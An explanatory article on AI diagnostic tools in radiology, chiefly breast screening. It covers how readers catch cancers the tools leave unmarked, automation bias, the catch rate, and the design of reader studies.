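# How well clinicians catch what AI diagnostic tools miss

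## Diagnostic AI tools, their readers and the findings they leave unmarked

Diagnostic AI tools are programs that analyse medical data, usually images, and alert a clinician to possible disease. The clinician still interprets the examination and decides how to care for the patient. According to Knowable Magazine, radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026.

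No AI diagnostic tool finds everything. An omission is disease that the tool fails to flag or mention, known in statistics as a false negative. Whether an omission harms the patient depends largely on the reader, the person who interprets the image with the tool's help. Readers are usually radiologists or specially trained radiographers, and they may well find the disease themselves.

Much of what researchers know about how well clinicians catch what AI tools miss comes from breast screening, where readers examine mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and decide which women to recall for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues write in *Computer Aided Detection* that software for this task has been on the market since 1998. The generation of software before deep learning is called computer-aided detection, or CAD.

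### From image to prompt

In guidance for manufacturers, the FDA breaks a detection program into stages. The program first cleans up the image and separates the organ from its surroundings. It then measures features of each region, such as its shape, and a classifier combines those measurements into a rating of how suspicious the region is. The classifier can be anything from a cut-off on one measurement to a neural network. Most current tools use deep networks, which developers train on large archives of examinations.

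Transpara, a commercial tool for mammograms, is a typical case. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (2026), the tool searches the four standard views, two of each breast, for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions. It combines what it finds into suspicious regions and gives each a score from 1 to 100. The highest region score determines a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination.

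The reader sees a prompt, meaning a mark or score on the image, only for regions that score above a threshold. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026) explains that Transpara marks regions scoring above 42 by default, a setting that limits false alarms. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026) reports that the prompt is a diamond for calcifications or a circle for soft tissue, and that it appears on at most two findings per view. At the default setting, a cancer that scores 40 therefore looks the same to the reader as one the program never picked out.

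Lowering the threshold would flag some of those cancers but also raise more false alarms. It would increase sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a tool or reader calls positive, and reduce specificity, the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, ran a commercial tool on mammograms of 1,200 breasts from the English screening programme's test sets. At the developer's threshold of 10, the tool left 36 of 318 cancerous breasts unflagged and raised false alarms on 111 of the other 882. At a threshold of 4.5, it left 25 unflagged and raised about 184 false alarms.

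Flagging eleven more cancers therefore meant about 73 more false alarms, or roughly seven each. The ratio would be worse in ordinary screening, because more than a quarter of the breasts in the test sets had cancer. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) examined a Swiss programme in which screening found about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at that prevalence, each extra cancer flagged would bring nearly 500 extra false alarms. This estimate is rough, since it treats per-breast and per-woman figures as interchangeable, but it shows why a vendor would accept some missed cancers.

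Whether a cancer counts as an AI omission depends on the threshold for flagging it. Taib and colleagues used a threshold score of 10 for the product Insight MMG, while the Swedish reader study *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 40 for the same product, to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. A cancer with a score of 25 would count as flagged in the first study and as an omission in the second.

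A single threshold also does not work equally well everywhere. Blum and colleagues applied a different tool to 22,673 Swiss mammograms and chose the threshold, 23, that gave the best sum of sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, the tool failed to flag 16 of the 115 cancers found at screening. Twelve of the 16 were on images from one make of X-ray machine, which had produced only a quarter of all the images and whose images tended to get much lower scores. Setting a separate threshold for each make reduced the misses for that make to eight and the total to 14. A reader who knows a tool's average miss rate may therefore still not know its miss rate on a particular machine.

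### Two forms of omission

In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) distinguish two ways a tool can miss a cancer. The cancer is "unmarked" if the tool places no prompts anywhere on the image, and "incorrectly marked" if it places prompts only in the wrong places.

Counting results by breast can hide cancers that the tool marked in the wrong place. In one of Taib and colleagues' examples, the tool gave a breast with an 8-millimetre cancer a score of 47, well above the threshold, but its marks were elsewhere. This would count as a detection in a study that counts breasts. The tool missed 36 of 318 breasts with cancer, but 41 of 328 individual cancers when it had to mark the right location. In another woman, the tool flagged two of three tumours in one breast. Missing the third could still have mattered, because the number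 and position of tumours affect whether a surgeon removes part or all of the breast.

When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked, the image looks clear to the reader, whereas a prompt in the wrong place draws the reader's eye away from the cancer. The misplaced prompt may still get the woman recalled, and the follow-up tests may then find the tumour, although they may start with a biopsy of the wrong place.

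### How the tool enters the reader's work

How an omission appears to the reader depends on when and how they see the tool's output. In the oldest arrangement, which the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) calls second-reader use, the reader interprets the image as usual, then turns on the tool's prompts, checks whether they mark anything overlooked, and revises the interpretation if necessary. If the tool has missed a cancer, no prompt appears at that location. In principle, the missing prompt does no harm, because the reader has already searched the image and reached an interpretation. The label of an early CAD device warned that a user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" because the device had not marked it.

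In practice, readers follow this rule less strictly. Alberdi and colleagues review ethnographic work in which one reader said of a case, "without the prompt I'd probably let it go", and others treated a missing prompt as a reason not to recall. They also conjecture that the tool can influence readers who follow the rule. A reader who expects prompts may mark doubtful cases "no recall" on the first pass, trusting the tool to flag the ones that matter. That reader never reverses a recall because of the tool, but still misses the doubtful cases it fails to flag.

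In concurrent use, the AI tool's prompts are available throughout the reading, so the reader may see them before searching the image. If the tool has missed a finding, the reader may then start with an image that has no marks, or has marks only in other places, and may have no unaided first reading to fall back on.

Triage software sorts the worklist. Under the US regulation reproduced on FindLaw, it notifies clinicians of urgent examinations but does not mark a location on the image. One product in Innolitics' device listings moves suspicious screening mammograms up the queue. When such a tool misses a cancer, the examination keeps its ordinary place, and the reader sees a routine case without a flag, possibly later than ideal.

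A tool may also label examinations as normal. If nobody then reads them, no clinician can catch a missed cancer. The FDA gives the example of a program that identifies normal MRI scans, which then need no review by a clinician. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) addresses the unsettled question of where to set the threshold for such a "rule-out" device. In other cases a clinician still reads the examination, but with a reassuring label beside the image. Transpara's vendor expects 0.25 cancers per 1,000 examinations in its low-risk category, or one in 4,000, so by that estimate the label is nearly always right.

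Other tools draft the written report. A draft may omit a finding or describe a diseased organ as normal, even when the text around the error is fluent and correct. To notice the error, the reader has to interpret the image independently and compare that interpretation with the draft, which takes up some of the time the draft was meant to save.

### One reader or two

In single reading, one person interprets each examination and may be the last who could catch a finding the AI tool left unmarked. In double reading, a second person also interprets it, and disagreements are resolved by discussion to reach consensus or by arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides.

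In European breast screening, two readers normally assess each examination. The guidance *Breast screening* (updated in September 2024) makes double reading mandatory in England's national programme. Screening centres there can choose whether to hide the first reader's verdict from the second, though paperwork sometimes reveals it. Disagreements can go to arbitration, and some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers found abnormal, to reduce a high recall rate. In Sweden, an examination goes to a consensus discussion if either reader finds it abnormal.

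Arbitration does little to catch a cancer that both readers missed, because such a case normally never reaches the arbitrator. According to the English guidance, the arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading". Any protection that two readers offer against a tool's omissions therefore has to come from the second reading itself, and it will be weaker if both readers look at the same image with the same prompt missing.

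In the United States, one reader usually interprets each screening mammogram. Solveig Hofvind, head of Norway's screening programme, and the radiologist Christoph Lee described a "single-reader paradigm" there in a letter covered in AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?*. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, as they stood in July 2026, favour two readers over one. They suggest using AI to support double reading and advise against replacing the two readers with one supported by AI. Both AI recommendations are conditional and rest on very low-certainty evidence.

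### Automation bias and the missing prompt

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves, so that the user repeats its errors. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues introduced the term in a 1998 study of pilots in a simulated flight and divided the resulting mistakes into two types. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on her research with Mosier, defines both. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive or warning without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In mammography, a reader makes an omission error by failing to recall a woman because no prompt marked her cancer, and a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt.

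One of Skitka's experiments isolates the omission error. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task that required responses to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid created new misses but still improved performance over the whole task, with about 89 correct responses against 84 without it.

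In a follow-up experiment, explaining both kinds of error to the students in advance reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each directive changed neither, nor did adding a second crew member. The second crew member result is only weak evidence against double reading, because the co-pilot shared the pilot's display and was also doing multiplication problems, whereas a second reader interprets the whole examination. A larger difference is that anyone who looked at the gauges could see the right answer, which is often not true of a mammogram.

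That difference makes omission errors harder to identify in medicine. When the tool and the reader both miss a cancer, the reader may have relied on the tool or may have been going to miss the cancer anyway. In a 2005 study, Alberdi and colleagues found that readers without CAD were also more likely to err on the cases that CAD got wrong. Only a comparison with unaided reading can separate the two explanations.

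An omission is harder to notice than a false alarm because it gives the reader no location to check. When a tool marks a harmless shadow, the reader can look at the spot, dismiss it and move on. To find something the tool left unmarked, the reader has to search the whole image as if the tool had never run, and do so on every examination, since nothing distinguishes the few that contain a missed finding. Omissions do not always cause more errors, though. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong directives more often than they missed unannounced events.

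Experience with the tool makes searching unmarked areas seem less worthwhile. The CAD product in the 2005 study had a sensitivity of up to 90%, and in one evaluation it placed an average of 2.06 prompts on each case. Alberdi and colleagues point out that when most prompts are false, the absence of prompts is more informative than their presence, and readers may come to treat an unprompted mammogram as normal. They are usually right, but when they are wrong they may not find out for months or years, until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. Readers recognize false alarms much sooner, often by looking again at the mammogram. A reader trying to match reliance to the tool's reliability, which researchers call trust calibration, therefore has plenty of evidence about its false alarms and very little about its omissions.

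The remaining questions are how many of the findings a tool omits are caught by its readers, a share known as the catch rate, and whether the answer holds for a reader who works alone.

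## How studies measure whether a reader catches an omission

The catch rate, C, is the share of a tool's omissions that readers still detect when using the tool. The unaided rate, U, is the share of those same omissions that readers detect without the tool. The loss, U − C, estimates the share that readers miss because the tool did not flag them.

The catch rate alone cannot show whether a tool does harm, because tools and people both tend to miss hard cases. Suppose a test set contains 100 cancers, and the tool flags 85 and misses 15. The same readers interpret all 100 with and without the tool.

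| | Cancers the tool flags (85) | Cancers the tool omits (15) | All cancers (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers find without the tool | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| Readers find with the tool | 77 | 6 | 83 |

The tool raises total detection from 81 to 83 cancers, so a study that published only overall sensitivity would report a small improvement. Among the cancers the tool misses, however, detection falls from 60% to 40%. Blaming the tool for all nine cancers that its users fail to catch in this group would overstate its effect, because they would have missed six without it. Comparing the 40% with the readers' overall unaided sensitivity of 81% would also overstate the loss, as 41 percentage points instead of 20.

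The three extra misses in the example are induced misses, meaning cancers that readers would detect unaided but miss when the tool does not flag them. Three is a net figure. Readers' decisions vary from one reading to the next even when nothing else changes, so readers using the tool might have missed five of the nine cancers and detected two others. Nobody can observe what a reader would have decided about the same image at the same moment without the tool, so a study can estimate how many misses a tool induces but can rarely show that the tool caused the miss in a particular patient.

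### When gains and losses cancel

Whether total detection rises or falls depends on how often the tool is right. Let s be the tool's sensitivity, g the gain in the readers' detection rate on flagged cancers, and L the loss on omitted ones. Then:

change in overall sensitivity = s × g − (1 − s) × L

In the example, g is 5 out of 85, or 5.9 percentage points, and L is 20 points. With s at 85%, the gain contributes 5 points and the loss removes 3, which leaves the 2 points in the table. Setting the change to zero gives the sensitivity at which gain and loss cancel:

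break-even sensitivity = L ÷ (L + g) = 20 ÷ 25.9, or about 77%

If the tool flags fewer than 77% of cancers, the readers in the example would find more cancers without it, because each cancer it misses lowers detection as much as 3.4 flagged cancers raise it.

The formula holds g and L fixed while s varies, but with real tools they would probably change too. A more sensitive tool leaves fewer omissions, and those are harder to catch. This lowers U, which is the upper limit on L. Readers may also rely more on a tool they have rarely seen fail, which would raise L. The formula also leaves out false alarms and counts every cancer as equal, although a tool could help readers find slow-growing tumours while distracting them from dangerous ones.

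### Tools and readers miss many of the same cases

The invented readers found 85% of the flagged cancers unaided but only 60% of the omitted ones. Real comparisons show similar gaps. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products for detecting brain haemorrhage on 3,902 head CT scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital that was not using any of them at the time. An on-call radiologist, typically still in training, had read each scan, and a board-certified radiologist had reread it within a few days.

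The best product, made by Aidoc, missed 17 of the 176 haemorrhages that the study confirmed. The paper's counts imply that the first reader had found 10 of those 17 (59%), compared with 142 of the 159 that the product flagged (89%). A weaker product missed 64, of which the first reader had found 43 (67%), compared with 109 of the 112 that this product flagged. The weaker product's omissions were, if anything, easier to find, presumably because they included some obvious haemorrhages as well as faint ones, so a high catch rate can be a sign of a poor tool.

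Järlevi and colleagues' counts show a good deal of overlap between the errors of AI and radiologists, although they write that the two often make non-overlapping errors. The first reader and the Aidoc product missed seven of the same haemorrhages, compared with the two or three expected if their misses were unrelated. For the weaker product, there were 21 shared misses, compared with about nine expected by chance.

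Even these figures may understate the overlap between the readers' misses and the products' misses, because nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both readers and all three products had called negative. If those scans contained five undetected haemorrhages, the share of the Aidoc product's misses that the first reader caught unaided would drop from 59% to 45%.

The way a study looks for disease can change the unaided rate much more than that. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) covers 454 cancers in the opposite breast of women who had already had breast cancer. The study took place in South Korea, where clinicians commonly add ultrasound to mammography for such women. The AI tool missed 183 cancers, and radiologists had found only 38 of them (21%) on mammography. The other 145 were found by other means, such as ultrasound, MRI or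 physical examination. In the screening data of Bernstein and colleagues, by contrast, a rule-out tool would have removed 223 cancers from the reading list, and radiologists in ordinary care had recalled 141 of them (63%).

The South Korean figure is low partly because extra imaging found cancers that are barely visible or invisible on mammograms. By contrast, if a study includes only cancers that readers originally found at screening, those readers' unaided rate is automatically 100%. A catch rate therefore needs to be compared with an unaided rate from the same cases.

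### What the omitted cancers look like

Some researchers have reviewed the omissions to judge whether a person could have seen them. Yee reports in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* that a team led by Ok Hee Woo of Korea University Guro Hospital ran the AI tool Insight MMG on mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive cancers. The team counted a cancer as missed if the tool failed to identify its precise location, and the tool missed 154, or 14%. The tool missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, the hormone-sensitive and most common type, compared with 14.5% of triple-negative and 9% of HER2-enriched cancers.

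Three radiologists, who did not know which cancers the tool had missed, graded 62% of the missed cancers as "actionable" and the rest as "under threshold". The most common reason for a miss was dense breast tissue (56 cancers), followed by a position outside the usual mammary zones (22). Co-author Sung Eun Song says in *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, that radiologists had also missed about a third of these cancers. This means they caught about two-thirds unaided.

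The 62% figure measures visibility, and readers could catch a smaller share in practice. Every woman in the audit had cancer, and a faint distortion that looks actionable in such a set may not stand out among hundreds of healthy mammograms.

van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, looked at cancers on which the same product and human readers had disagreed. They began with 1,829 examinations from earlier experiments and ended with 26 cancers, 15 that the AI had missed and 11 that people had missed. Fourteen radiologists then described each one without knowing which side had missed it. The AI-missed cancers were smaller, with a median size of 9 millimetres against 21. The radiologists also found them less suspicious, although that difference was not statistically significant.

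The radiologists gave the AI-missed cancers a median probability of malignancy of only 15%, even though they knew the set was full of difficult cases. For one of the earlier experiments, van Winkel and colleagues had treated a probability above 30% as equivalent to a recall. At that threshold, at least half of the ratings would not have led to a recall. The selection rule also favoured cancers that people can see, because the study included an AI-missed cancer only if at least one earlier reader had found it suspicious. Because there were so few cases, the study is better evidence about the kind of cancer that AI misses than about how often readers would catch it.

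No reader could catch some of the cancers that AI tools miss. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening examination and before the next one is due. The AI tool had given 19 of them a low score at the earlier screening. Radiologists who reviewed those images knowing that a cancer had later appeared still classified 12 of the 19 examinations as truly negative. Even perfect readers could therefore have caught at most seven of the cancers (37%).

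The visible share of the omissions is therefore the upper limit on the catch rate, but a reader's unaided rate is a more realistic target. A reader can exceed that rate only if the tool helps indirectly, for instance by saving time that the reader then spends on the unmarked parts of the image. In the Stockholm data, if both readers ignored the missing flags, the first would catch 59% of the Aidoc product's omissions and the second would catch 15 of the 17, or 88%. A catch rate of 60% would therefore be about the best to expect from the first reader but far below the second reader's unaided rate.

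Forecasts of how a reader and a tool will perform together can hide this loss. Järlevi and colleagues counted a haemorrhage as detected if either the first reader or the Aidoc product had found it, which gave a combined sensitivity of 96.0%. This rule assumes no loss. If the first reader stopped finding half of the ten haemorrhages that the product had missed, the combined sensitivity would be 93.2%. The researchers call their model an idealized upper bound and note that it leaves out automation bias.

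### Reading with and without the tool

Some designs produce a catch rate but nothing to compare it with. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), five radiologists and an AI tool each served as first reader for 220 women's mammograms. Four other radiologists then read the same mammograms with a first reader's marks on the screen, chosen at random to be either the AI's or a person's. Across both kinds of first reader, the second readers found the cancer in 20 of the 52 readings (38%) where the first reader had missed it, and kept it in 303 of the 316 where the first reader had marked it.

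The second readers always had someone else's marks in view, so the 38% could mean that the unmarked cancers were very hard to see, that the second readers relied on the marks, or both.

The usual remedy is to have every reader interpret every case twice, once with the tool and once without. Differences between readers and between cases then cancel out, and the FDA notes that this fully crossed design has the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. However, a reader who spotted a faint tumour in the first session may recognize the image in the second. This raises the catch rate in the second session, so the study understates how much the tool lowers the catch rate if the aided session comes second, and overstates it if the unaided session does.

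Researchers can have half the readers start with the tool and half without it, so that the two biases offset each other. They can also leave a long gap between sessions, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks. Haygood, Smith and Sun (2018), in *Memory bias in observer-performance literature*, cite an experiment in which a gap of 50 days removed any conscious memory of the images. They also examined 68 published experiments that were open to this bias. Only 22 deliberately balanced the order of the sessions, 15 used an order that could create bias, and the median gap was 14 days.

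In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003) gave 19 Italian radiologists 120 screening mammograms that the original readers had all called negative. In 31 of the women, cancer appeared within the next two years. The radiologists read the set unaided and then, one or two weeks later, with CAD printouts. Reported sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%.

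CAD had left 16 of the cancers unmarked. For these, the radiologists reported a suspicion of cancer in 77 of 304 readings without CAD (25%) and in only 31 of 304 with it (10%), a loss of 15 percentage points. The headline result did not show this loss because Ciatto and colleagues assumed that readers would never drop a finding that CAD left unmarked, so they counted every detection from the unaided session as a detection with CAD too.

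If the total includes the radiologists' actual decisions on the unmarked cancers, the gain falls from 58 readings to at most 12, and sensitivity with CAD falls from 42% to about 34%. Memory probably does not explain the loss, since it should have helped in the second session. However, the radiologists may have treated that session partly as a check of the printed marks. No group read the set twice without CAD, so it is unclear how much their answers would have changed anyway.

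In a sequential design, the reader records an opinion, turns on the tool and immediately revises the opinion. The reader is supposed to remember the image, so memory is not a problem. The design suits tools that act as a second reader, but researchers can learn little from it about concurrent use, in which the tool is on from the start. If readers search less carefully in the first pass because they know that prompts are coming, the design can also fail to measure the resulting loss in performance.

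Using separate groups avoids the memory problem but requires more readers, because readers differ in skill. Skitka's flight simulation used this design. The loss on the unannounced events was about 38 percentage points, and it could be that large because almost anyone who looked at the gauges could see the events. In the Italian experiment, readers found only a quarter of the unmarked cancers unaided, so the loss could not have exceeded 25 points however heavily they relied on CAD.

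### Natural and planted omissions

An experiment can use a tool's real omissions or create artificial ones. Real omissions are as hard to catch as those in practice, but they are rare. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 systematic review, lists studies in which Transpara missed 7 cancers in 9,581 examinations, 9 in 17,896 and 105 in 114,421. These rates range from about one omission per 2,000 examinations to one per 1,100.

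Enriched test sets contain far more disease than a clinic sees, but still few omissions. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six experiments that had between 27 and 100 cases in a reading session. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, the AI missed 8 of 95 cancers. Extra readers make the average more stable, but they all look at the same few omissions, so one unusual case can still change the result substantially. For example, in *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026), a pilot study with ten cancers, the AI did poorly on two. About 63% of the human readers found one of these, and fewer than half found the other.

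When a tool omits few findings, readers can improve greatly overall almost regardless of how many omissions they catch. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (2026), the average reader found 127 of 170 strokes without AI and 154 with it. The tool's sensitivity was 94.1%, which implies that it flagged 160 strokes and omitted ten. The average reader could have found 154 whether they caught all ten omissions or none.

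In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* (2026), a study of video from swallowed cameras, readers caught none of the lesions that the AI tool failed to flag. Every lesion they recorded with AI had been flagged. Readers missed 211 of 1,550 lesions without AI and 18 with it, so the tool omitted at most 18.

The invented example has the same weakness. If each of its 15 omissions were read only once, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 16% to 68% for the catch rate and from 32% to 84% for the unaided rate. A study would need about 95 omissions in each of two separate groups, again with one reading per cancer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. A tool with 85% sensitivity would have to process about 630 cancers to miss 95.

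Experimenters can get around the shortage of real omissions by creating them. They delete the prompt from a cancer that the tool flagged, then show the image with the prompt to some readers and without it to others. Both groups see the same cancer, so its difficulty cannot explain a difference in how often they detect it. But a cancer that the tool flagged is probably easier to see than one it would miss. Readers would then find more of these cancers unaided, so their detection rate has further to fall when the prompt is missing. Readers may also trust the tool less after it overlooks something obvious.

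To measure the harm from a planted omission, a study also needs a third version of the image, read with no tool. Suppose readers find a cancer 75% of the time with a correct prompt, 60% with no tool, and 40% when the tool runs but leaves the cancer unmarked. The gap between the first and last figures is 35 points, of which 20 are the loss caused by the omission and 15 are the benefit of a correct prompt.

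Some experimenters write all of the tool's output themselves, which lets them set any error rate and test tools that do not yet exist. But simulated marks may not reproduce a real product's recurring errors. The Stockholm product, for example, repeatedly mistook the membrane between the halves of the brain for blood. Readers also lack the months of use that shape trust in a real tool. Any case set with unusually many omissions or diseased patients can change how readers behave, as the FDA warns about enriched sets in general.

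### Scoring by case or by lesion

When a study scores by case, the reader gets credit for detecting a cancer if they recall the patient for any reason. Scoring by lesion also requires the reader to locate the cancer correctly. Case-level scoring can inflate the catch rate, because a false prompt elsewhere in the image may lead the reader to recall the patient, which then counts as catching the omission. In the invented example, two such recalls would raise the catch rate from 40% to 53% and hide most of the loss.

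Readers commonly recall a patient with cancer because of a spot that is not the cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined the paper forms from an experiment in which 50 British readers interpreted the same mammograms with and without CAD. For 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall, they traced which spot had led to each recall. In about 13.5% of the recalls, the reader had picked out something other than the cancer. There were 196 such recalls with CAD and 196 without, so CAD did not cause the problem. A count of recalled patients would have treated all of them as detections.

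Scoring by lesion also revealed an effect that the original experiment had not detected. The 45 cancers had 82 visible features, of which CAD had correctly prompted 48. With CAD, readers judged the prompted features suspicious 2.0 percentage points more often and the others 3.7 points less often. Weighted by the number of features, the gain and loss nearly cancel, leaving a net fall of about 0.4 points, which matches the overall change in the paper and is not statistically significant. By the break-even formula, CAD needed to prompt 65% of the features correctly to avoid a net fall, and it prompted 59%.

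The scoring method also changes the number of omissions, sometimes by more than in Taib and colleagues' test sets. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes 18 interval cancers. The tool gave ten of the examinations an intermediate or elevated score but marked the eventual cancer in only three. If either score counts as a flag, the tool omitted eight cancers when scored by case and 15 when scored by lesion.

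Lesion-level scoring needs a rule for deciding when a reader's mark matches the disease. The rule might require the mark to overlap the tumour's outline, for example, or to contain the tumour's centre. The FDA advises manufacturers to fix the rule before the study begins, since a looser rule can count a near miss as a detection.

### A failed search or a stricter threshold

Using the tool can lead a reader to miss an unmarked cancer in two ways. The reader may not look at the cancer properly, because the prompts drew attention elsewhere or because an image without prompts seemed to need only a quick look. Or the reader may see the cancer but judge it harmless, because they now require stronger evidence before recalling a woman for something the tool didn't mark.

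The stricter threshold can be partly reasonable. Suppose a reader recalls women for any shadow with more than a 5% chance of being cancer, and gives a faint shadow a 10% chance. The tool flags 85% of cancers and 20% of harmless shadows of this kind, so a missing prompt is much more likely if the shadow is harmless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then lowers the chance of cancer from 10% to about 2%, and the reader doesn't recall the woman.

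The mistake is applying the tool's average sensitivity to a faint shadow. If the tool flags only half of the cancers that look like this one, the chance of cancer after a missing prompt is about 6.5%, and the reader should still recall the woman. Alberdi and colleagues object to calling this kind of reliance "complacency". They argue that it may be inevitable when the task is demanding and the features the tool leaves unprompted are usually harmless.

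Decisions on healthy cases help distinguish a failed search from a stricter threshold. Both reduce false alarms in places the AI did not mark, but they differ in how many cancers the reader misses for the same reduction. A reader with a stricter threshold first dismisses the least suspicious findings, most of which are harmless, while a reader who fails to search misses obvious cancers as well as doubtful shadows.

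Researchers can distinguish a stricter threshold from a failed search using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate across all possible thresholds. A stricter threshold moves the reader along the curve, whereas a failed search puts the reader below it. To apply this to omissions, researchers would have to draw the curve using only cases the AI did not prompt, and few test sets contain enough cancers of this kind.

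Forms that record a level of suspicion for each spot can also help show whether a reader saw a cancer, since a reader who marks it but rates it harmless has seen it. In the 2008 analysis, CAD made readers 4.7 points less likely to mark an unprompted cancer feature at any level of suspicion. Readers may have failed to see these features, or they may have noticed them and dismissed them without leaving a mark. Eye-movement recordings can help distinguish these cases by showing whether a reader looked at the cancer and for how long.

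## Reading experiments with mammograms

Research on how mammogram readers respond to CAD's omissions began with a trial by Paul Taylor of University College London and his colleagues. They asked 50 British readers to interpret 180 cases with and without the ImageChecker, an early CAD product, and found no significant change in sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi's group re-examined the paper forms from these readings in 2008. The trial provided little evidence of what readers do when CAD fails, because CAD missed only about 16 of the cancers.

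Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) tried to fill that gap in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Most of them worked at a centre for software reliability, and they treated the reader and the tool as two components of one system. To predict how often such a system fails, an engineer needs to know how often the reader fails when the tool already has. They believed that nobody had yet reported automation bias in the CAD literature, although Ciatto and colleagues' Italian data from the previous year show the same kind of loss.

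### Twenty missed cancers in sixty cases

Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 cases from the manufacturer's archive, half of them with cancer. CAD had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 unmarked, so it had missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about a third in the trial.

Twenty readers from the trial took part, and the researchers wanted the session to seem like a continuation of it. They kept the size of the set and the number of correctly marked cancers close to those in the trial, and did not tell the readers that the tool would perform much worse. The instructions also stayed the same. Readers looked at the films in the normal way, consulted a paper printout with the prompts, and decided whether to recall each woman.

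On average, the readers recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% for readers using CAD in the trial. To find out whether the cases were simply very hard, Alberdi and colleagues asked 19 other readers to interpret them without CAD. These readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| Share of correct decisions | 20 readers with CAD | 19 readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers CAD left unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
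| Cancers CAD marked only in the wrong places (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers CAD marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Healthy cases without prompts (18) | 94% | 88% |
| Healthy cases with prompts (12) | 92% | 87% |

Across the 20 cancers the AI missed, readers caught about 39% with its help and 57% without it, a loss of 18 percentage points. The loss was twice as large for unmarked cancers as for incorrectly marked ones. These figures count women recalled, not tumours correctly located, so they may understate the loss for incorrectly marked cancers.

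The 21% also averages over large differences between the nine unmarked cancers. Sixteen of the 20 readers with CAD recalled one of them, which accounted for about two-fifths of the group's correct decisions on all nine. Seven others were each recalled by at most two readers with CAD. Two of those seven were recalled by none, although six readers without CAD recalled one of the two and four recalled the other.

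### How visible the cancers were

Six senior readers from the group without CAD then re-examined the 30 cancers, knowing where each one was. They estimated how many of their colleagues would recall each woman, and their estimates correlated strongly (0.84) with the actual results. Using their comments, Alberdi and colleagues classified six of the cancers as probably occult, meaning invisible on a mammogram. CAD had left four of the six unmarked and had marked the other two incorrectly.

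Without those six, readers with CAD made correct decisions on 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it. For the incorrectly marked cancers, the figures were 55% and 67%. Both differences remained statistically significant. The loss on unmarked cancers shrank only from 25 percentage points to 21, so invisible tumours cannot explain most of it.

Some of the six cancers may have been visible. The published percentages imply that readers without CAD recalled the women with the four unmarked cancers in about 36% of readings, three times as often as they recalled healthy women whose images had no prompts. With CAD, the figure was about 6%. Perhaps some readers saw a sign of cancer that the senior readers had dismissed. Or they may have recalled the women for another reason, since the senior readers rated nearly all of these mammograms as dense and of poor technical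 quality. If the readers did see the cancers, removing these cases makes the harm from CAD look smaller than it was.

### Two groups that may have differed

Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random. They describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, but 12 of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it. Only 11 of the 19 readers without CAD had taken part in the trial.

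The results for correctly marked cancers give some reason to suspect that the groups themselves differed. Readers with CAD recalled fewer of these cancers too, although the prompts should have helped them. The nine-point gap was not statistically significant, but the same readers also recalled fewer healthy women. A group that was more reluctant to recall women in general would produce both results, and it would also miss more of the unmarked cancers.

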